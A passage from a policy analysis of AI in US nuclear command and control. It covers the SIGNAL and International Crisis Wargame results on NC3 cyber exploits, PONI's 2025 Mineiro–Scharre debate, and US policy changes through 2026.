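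The important distinction is between screening sensor data and summarizing information. Engineers can state a sensor's requirements in numbers, but they can't do that for the requirement that a summary be fair. Fishberg supports this with a theorem from research on algorithmic fairness, which shows that a classifier's error rates can't all be equal across groups unless the groups have the same base rates or the classifier never makes a mistake. The theorem seems an odd fit for, say, a report on a North Korean reactor, which doesn't sort anything into groups. His simpler point, that nobody has a mathematical definition of a fair summary, is enough to support the distinction.

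He concludes that confidence in the uses beyond sensor screening "rightfully remains low", and that nuclear-armed states should talk to each other about keeping people in the loop. This is more useful than a general warning about AI because it gives engineers a place to start. But it also puts AI at the front of the warning chain, where false alarms begin. Even if engineers proved that a detector never misses a certain heat signature, the officer on duty would still have to judge whether the signature meant an attack.

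In a chapter in the same collection, Ariel Phuphaphantakarn warns that leaders who believe the enemy operates at machine speed may feel they have to hurry and skip their usual checks. No proof would remove this danger, because the belief alone could cause it, whatever software the enemy really has.

### Seventeen games of SIGNAL

PONI's members also served as research subjects on December 5, 2018, when they and some affiliated professionals played 17 games of SIGNAL, a board game about nuclear escalation. The University of California, Berkeley, developed the game with the Sandia and Livermore laboratories, using a $500,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

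Reinhardt (2019), in *Gaming Methods for Studying Deterrence in Hypothetical Escalation Scenarios*, explains that the researchers wanted to know how "tailored" nuclear weapons affect deterrence. These weapons include precise low-yield ones and ones designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse. Supporters say a threat to use a smaller weapon is more credible, while critics fear that leaders would find it easier to use one.

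In the wargame SIGNAL, three players each lead an imaginary country, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Each round starts with threats and diplomacy, followed by the players' moves and an accounting of the results. Players hold cards for conventional, nuclear and cyber attacks and for building towns and cities, and they can trade and negotiate treaties (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021, *Experiences with SIGNAL*). The game involves little chance and can be won in several ways. The researchers randomly assign players to versions with different weapons and compare how often the games "go nuclear".

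*Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis* (Lakkaraju and Reddie, 2019) lists four board-game sessions, of which PONI's was the largest, with 17 of the 50 games. People played over 375 games of an online version soon after its release in May 2019, but it was open to anybody. The board game was for people who already knew something about the subject, and PONI could bring together about 50 of them on one day.

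The 2019 results don't answer the question. Lakkaraju and Reddie report that players concentrated on shared borders, small neighboring states, and military or other valuable targets. They also chart how games moved from one kind of conflict to another, but call these results preliminary and "for illustration only". Reinhardt's diagram shows what each possible outcome would mean but doesn't report what happened. Neither presentation reports PONI's games separately. SIGNAL has limited relevance to AI because the experiment varied the nuclear weapons, not how players received warnings or sent orders.

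### The International Crisis Wargame

The other game was about NC3 itself. The cyber exercise at PONI's July 2019 conference at Sandia was a session of the International Crisis Wargame, which researchers from the Naval War College and Stanford's Hoover Institution ran in several countries. Schneider and colleagues write that they held the Sandia game with PONI, and that the players were the laboratory's nuclear experts and early-career policy specialists. PONI scheduled a virtual version for October 7, 2020, in which players in groups of five would act as a "notional cabinet", according to CSIS's *2020 PONI Virtual Fall Conference* (2020).

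The full study had 580 players in 115 teams, but it is unclear whether they include the October 2020 players. Schneider, in *International Crisis Stability War Game*, dates the series from 2017 to 2020, and the list of sites includes a virtual one. But the study's quotations have dated codes, and the latest is from May 2020.

Each team governs "Our State", which disputes a border region with the equally strong "Other State". Both states have nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising and takes over the region. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams write a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action.

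The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings, which differed only in whether the team had an "exploit" against Other State's NC3 and whether it learned that Other State had one against its own. The exploit was a way to hack the system that would probably succeed and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
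|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. If the four groups were about the same size, the percentages for the second scenario mean that roughly six teams with only the exploit used them, as did roughly three with both. The difference between 21 and 11 percent could therefore easily be due to chance. But if the exploit made no difference, the probability that all nine or so of those teams would have had one is well under 1 percent.

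This is close to the opposite of what much of the literature on cyber attacks and nuclear weapons predicts. Players with a vulnerability and no exploit often said that it made them more careful, whereas many scholars expected a state that feared for its NC3 to fire early, before it lost the ability to fire. The exploit seems to have made teams bold. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce campaign (an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces or their command systems) in the second scenario, 39 included hacking the enemy's NC3, and 19 of those combined it with attacks by other means. The briefing described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain language, but players trusted the exploit and often played down the vulnerability. Over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans.

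Several of the quotations are dated July 10, 2019, the second day of PONI's conference, so they very probably come from the Sandia game. One player whose team had only the exploit wanted to use it to remove the enemy's ability to retaliate and then "overwhelm them with our nuke", but the rest of the team overruled the idea. A player on a vulnerable team explained the team's restraint by saying, "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit."

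Many of the vulnerable teams responded by planning for automated launch or for predelegation, which means giving lower-level commanders the authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Another, which had no exploit but planned a cyber attack anyway, wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

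These teams turned to automation because they feared that a human order wouldn't get through, not because they had new evidence that machines make good decisions. A policy of keeping a human in the loop could therefore come under the most pressure in a crisis, when a government begins to doubt its own communications. It would then be improvising Fishberg's Level 5, with no time for the formal proofs he relies on even at Level 1, where AI only screens sensor data. The teams that planned to announce their arrangements recognized that an automatic threat deters only an enemy who knows about it. But Johnson argues that such a threat is hard to demonstrate before a crisis. He likens the government to a driver playing chicken who has pulled off the steering wheel but can't show the other driver that it is gone.

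Although the game didn't involve AI advice or false information, it supports Johnson's worry that a tool can make leaders overconfident. It gives less support to his idea that uncertainty makes leaders escalate, since the uncertain teams mostly held back.

It is hard to say how far the results apply to real governments. The states were hypothetical, and only 16 percent of players described themselves as nuclear experts. No live opponent answered a team's moves, so a team that hacked the enemy's NC3 never saw how the enemy reacted. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically strong, so that if it had no effect in the game, they could be sure a weaker one wouldn't either. It did have an effect, so the percentages reflect something like a worst case. A real exploit would probably be less dependable, although the teams that invented their own exploits suggest that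 people may overrate a weak one too.

Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading NC3 over more sites and routes, so that no attacker can be confident of shutting it down. This might also reduce the temptation to automate, because a government that expects its orders to arrive has less reason to give them in advance.

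## What did PONI's 2025 public debate on AI in nuclear command establish?

PONI has held public debates since 2009, and unlike its conferences, they are on the record. The January 2024 debate was about American nuclear targeting policy. The motion on January 24, 2025 was that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in NC3.

Sarah Mineiro, who had worked in the Pentagon and now ran the company Tanagra Enterprises, spoke for the motion. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, spoke against it. Scharre wrote *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons. Each had eight minutes to open and four for rebuttal, then took questions from Chris Andrews, a fellow at the National Defense University, and from the audience. Just over a hundred people were in the room, including that year's nuclear scholars, according to the transcript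 in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025).

Heather Williams, the moderator, connected the subject to two events of November 2024. President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed in a joint statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A few days later, General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, explained at CSIS what he wanted to use AI for.

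In CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), Cotton corrected the impression some people had taken from his speech the month before that he wanted AI to make nuclear decisions. He said he wanted it to help with planning and with terabytes of data that his staff had no time to use. If the president gave him a task, he would like to come back with options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. He joked that STRATCOM had no WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a war in the film *WarGames*, and never would.

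### The two cases

Mineiro argued that AI was suitable for all of NC3, except that it should never have the authority to release weapons by itself. She told the audience that her claim was "probably a little exaggerated for the purposes of debate."

Her first argument was that NC3 already uses AI. NC3 consists of more than 200 Pentagon programs, from radios to satellites, and AI helps design their chips, process their images and analyze missile warning data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) supports her. It summarizes a February 2025 workshop where 30 specialists broadly agreed that early warning and signal processing already used AI. But the workshop's example, combining data from several command centers, involved "classic AI", which follows rules that programmers wrote. Scharre was more worried about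 neural networks, which learn their own patterns from data. The older software's record is weak evidence that neural networks would be safe.

Mineiro also argued that AI could give a president more time. An intercontinental missile takes about 25 to 30 minutes to arrive. If software classified the launch and worked out the flight path faster, the president would have more of those minutes to decide what to do. Nobody at the debate estimated how many. Johnson's figure for the first assessment of a warning was less than three minutes, which suggests that even instant software would save no more than that at this step. The extra time would be useful only if the president believed the result. Scharre replied that an algorithm's prediction might just add noise, because leaders would have to work out whether to trust it. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop added that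 fast analysis could encourage leaders to decide faster, and that governments could gain time in other ways, such as by changing their doctrine.

Her last argument, that AI helps with planning, exercises and modeling, met less resistance. Scharre distinguished tools that affect a nuclear decision from tools used elsewhere in the nuclear enterprise, and did not object to using AI to design chips or land aircraft.

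Scharre called AI "a completely unreliable technology that we do not understand". His main argument, which Johnson and Fishberg also made, was that there is no data from a real nuclear war to train software on. A system could work well for years in peacetime, earn its operators' trust and then fail in the first real crisis because the situation was unlike anything in its training. He too cited the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which people were only nominally in control.

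Scharre also told the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in a bunker outside Moscow in 1983 when an alert reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov wondered why there were only five, since a surprise attack should be overwhelming. He also knew that the satellite warning system was new and might not work properly, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre said an AI system would have done whatever its training had taught it to do.

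This is a good argument for keeping someone like Petrov in the chain, but a weaker one against better software, because a machine raised the false alarm and a more accurate one might have spared Petrov the decision. Andrews made a similar point about another of Scharre's examples. In 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and unknowingly flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Andrews suggested that an automated reminder might have been useful. Scharre agreed that simple checks could help, and said he was concerned about systems too complex for their operators to understand.

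### Always and never

Both debaters appealed to the same rule, which nuclear officials call "always/never". The weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them by accident or without authority. Mineiro said NC3 was the one area where she would never choose to accept risk, but she trusted the Pentagon to adopt AI within that rule. Scharre thought no AI system could meet it. He said software that was right 80 or 90 percent of the time might be fine for reading X-rays, but not for NC3.

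In a warning system, the two halves of the rule conflict. A detector sensitive enough to catch every attack will raise more false alarms, and one strict enough to avoid false alarms may miss an attack. A better detector can reduce both kinds of error, so Mineiro's position is not contradictory. But it would be very hard to show that a detector would perform better in a real attack, because every warning of a nuclear missile attack on the United States so far has been false. Missile tests and space launches show what a launch looks like, but they do not provide data on hundreds of launches at once while an enemy jams the sensors.

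Scharre's standard of zero tolerance for failures is too strict if taken literally. His own list of accidents shows that the people and machines now in charge don't meet it either. The fairer comparison is between NC3 with a particular tool and NC3 without it. Scharre answered this too, much as Fishberg did, by arguing that engineers can test self-driving cars on real roads, but nuclear forces have no equivalent way to test AI and couldn't accept the accidents that would happen along the way. This is probably his best argument, because it would still hold if AI became much more capable.

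### What was left to disagree about

Since both of them wanted a human to make the launch decision, the dispute was about the information that reaches that human. (Neither considered how firm that commitment would be in a war, although some teams in the International Crisis Wargame planned for automated launch once they feared for their NC3.)

Mineiro's position narrowed during the debate. She said that by AI she mainly meant software that finds patterns in huge amounts of data, not generative AI, and that she did not expect AI to help write the response to an attack. In her closing remarks, she placed most of AI's value early in the sequence, in planning and identification. Scharre used his closing remarks to approve of using computer vision to identify an adversary's mobile missile launchers. On Fishberg's scale, Mineiro started by defending nearly everything below Level 5 and ended not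 far above Level 1, where Scharre already accepted at least one use. Cotton's hope of giving the president options within minutes arguably goes further than Mineiro's final position.

Scharre opposed using AI to predict a surprise attack. He called this "a terrible application" because there are no data to train such a system on and the right answer depends on context. The use Mineiro cared about most, judging that a signal is a launch and that the missile is heading for a particular place, falls between recognizing a launcher and predicting an attack. Scharre objected in general to relying on AI for information that might look different in a crisis, but he never said clearly whether this ruled out launch detection.

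Each of them also made a concession. When an audience member asked who should be accountable if AI failed, Mineiro said it was always the human who made the decision. Williams then asked whether anyone could always trace who was ultimately responsible if AI had supplied some of the information and something went wrong. "No," Mineiro answered. "You would not." This weakens her case, because a president could be accountable for a launch without having had any way to know the warning was wrong. Errors are hard to trace through 200 programs even without AI. But investigators can read the code of conventional software afterwards, as Scharre pointed out about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, while nobody can read a neural network's reasons in the same way.

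Adam Reynolds, one of the nuclear scholars, asked Scharre whether explainable AI would change his mind. Scharre said it would be a "gamechanger" if engineers could really see why a model behaved as it did and adjust it. He did not count a chatbot's explanation of its own answer as explainable AI, since that explanation may have little to do with the real cause, just as people can be wrong about their own motives.

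Scharre thought in January 2025 that this was still a long way off. According to the report of a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists held a month later, little was known about how and when models would break down, and their ability to evaluate themselves was at an early stage.

The debaters said less about other countries, even though strategic stability depends on how those countries react. Andrews asked how adversaries would respond if the United States put more AI into NC3. Mineiro acknowledged "room there for real consternation" and noted that Russia and China were also investing heavily in AI. A journalist asked whether the stakes would rise if China moved toward launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. Mineiro rejected the premise on the grounds that a human would still decide, and Scharre answered a broader question about the changing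 nuclear balance. Neither explained how a government could reassure a rival that can't inspect its software. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought states might assume the worst, namely that an adversary had connected its early warning system directly to an automated launch.

At the end, Williams observed that there was more agreement than at the start. PONI did not hold a vote, so there is no measure of whether either speaker changed anyone's mind.

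### U.S. policy before and after the debate

Congress had already addressed part of the question in the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which became law a month before the debate. Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". In the same section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it welcomed AI for planning and for making early warning networks more secure. The human action that Congress insisted on comes after the president has decided, so the section hardly limits how AI may shape the decision.

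The Biden administration had gone further in October 2024, when it banned agencies from using AI to remove the human from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, and allowed no waivers, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The word "informing" covered what Mineiro and Scharre were disputing. Given the ban, the Federation of American Scientists' summary overstated the gap when it said that no government guidance existed to constrain AI in NC3. The workshop made a narrower and more convincing complaint, that the government had no known criteria for judging a particular proposal or for comparing it with a solution that doesn't use AI.

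That ban has probably lapsed. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) to speed up the use of AI in national security. It rescinded Biden's memorandum on the subject "and associated guidance". The list of banned uses had come with Biden's memorandum. Trump's text does not mention nuclear weapons, though he also ordered a classified annex that may cover them. The new policy requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not include Scharre's condition that someone be able to explain what they do.

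Opinions of the memorandum differ. The privacy group EPIC titled its 2026 piece *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break", and Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw more continuity than change. They were judging the memorandum as a whole, and continuity is harder to find on nuclear weapons, unless the annex restores the ban.

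Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cited this directive in a statement to NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) as evidence that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon has never clearly defined that phrase.

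Liang was reporting on a bill that would put a firmer rule into law, a draft defense act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10, 2026. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. By mid-October the full House had passed its own defense bill, while the Senate's text was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The Senate's prohibition would settle a question on which Mineiro and Scharre already agreed, but not the one they debated.

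STRATCOM's public position has changed little. Its current commander, Admiral Richard Correll, said at a 2026 intelligence conference in Tampa that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. But he also said it could flag signs of change long before a human analyst, giving leaders more warning, and provide tools to support their decisions. He was speaking about intelligence in general, but if STRATCOM used AI this way to warn of nuclear attack, it would be close to the predictive warning that Scharre called a terrible idea.

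NC3's designers may still have time to choose which parts to keep free of AI. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that much of the system was too old to run modern AI. In 2026, Correll told STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was modernizing NC3 and integrating AI at the same time, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

Outsiders may not see those choices. Scharre had praised the promise in the Pentagon's last published Nuclear Posture Review to always keep a human in the loop. In 2026 the Pentagon was conducting a smaller, closely held review instead, according to five participants in past reviews, writing in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026). One of them was Frank Miller, who had spoken in PONI's 2024 debate on targeting. If the Pentagon keeps the results secret, the public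 may not learn whether it has kept the promise.
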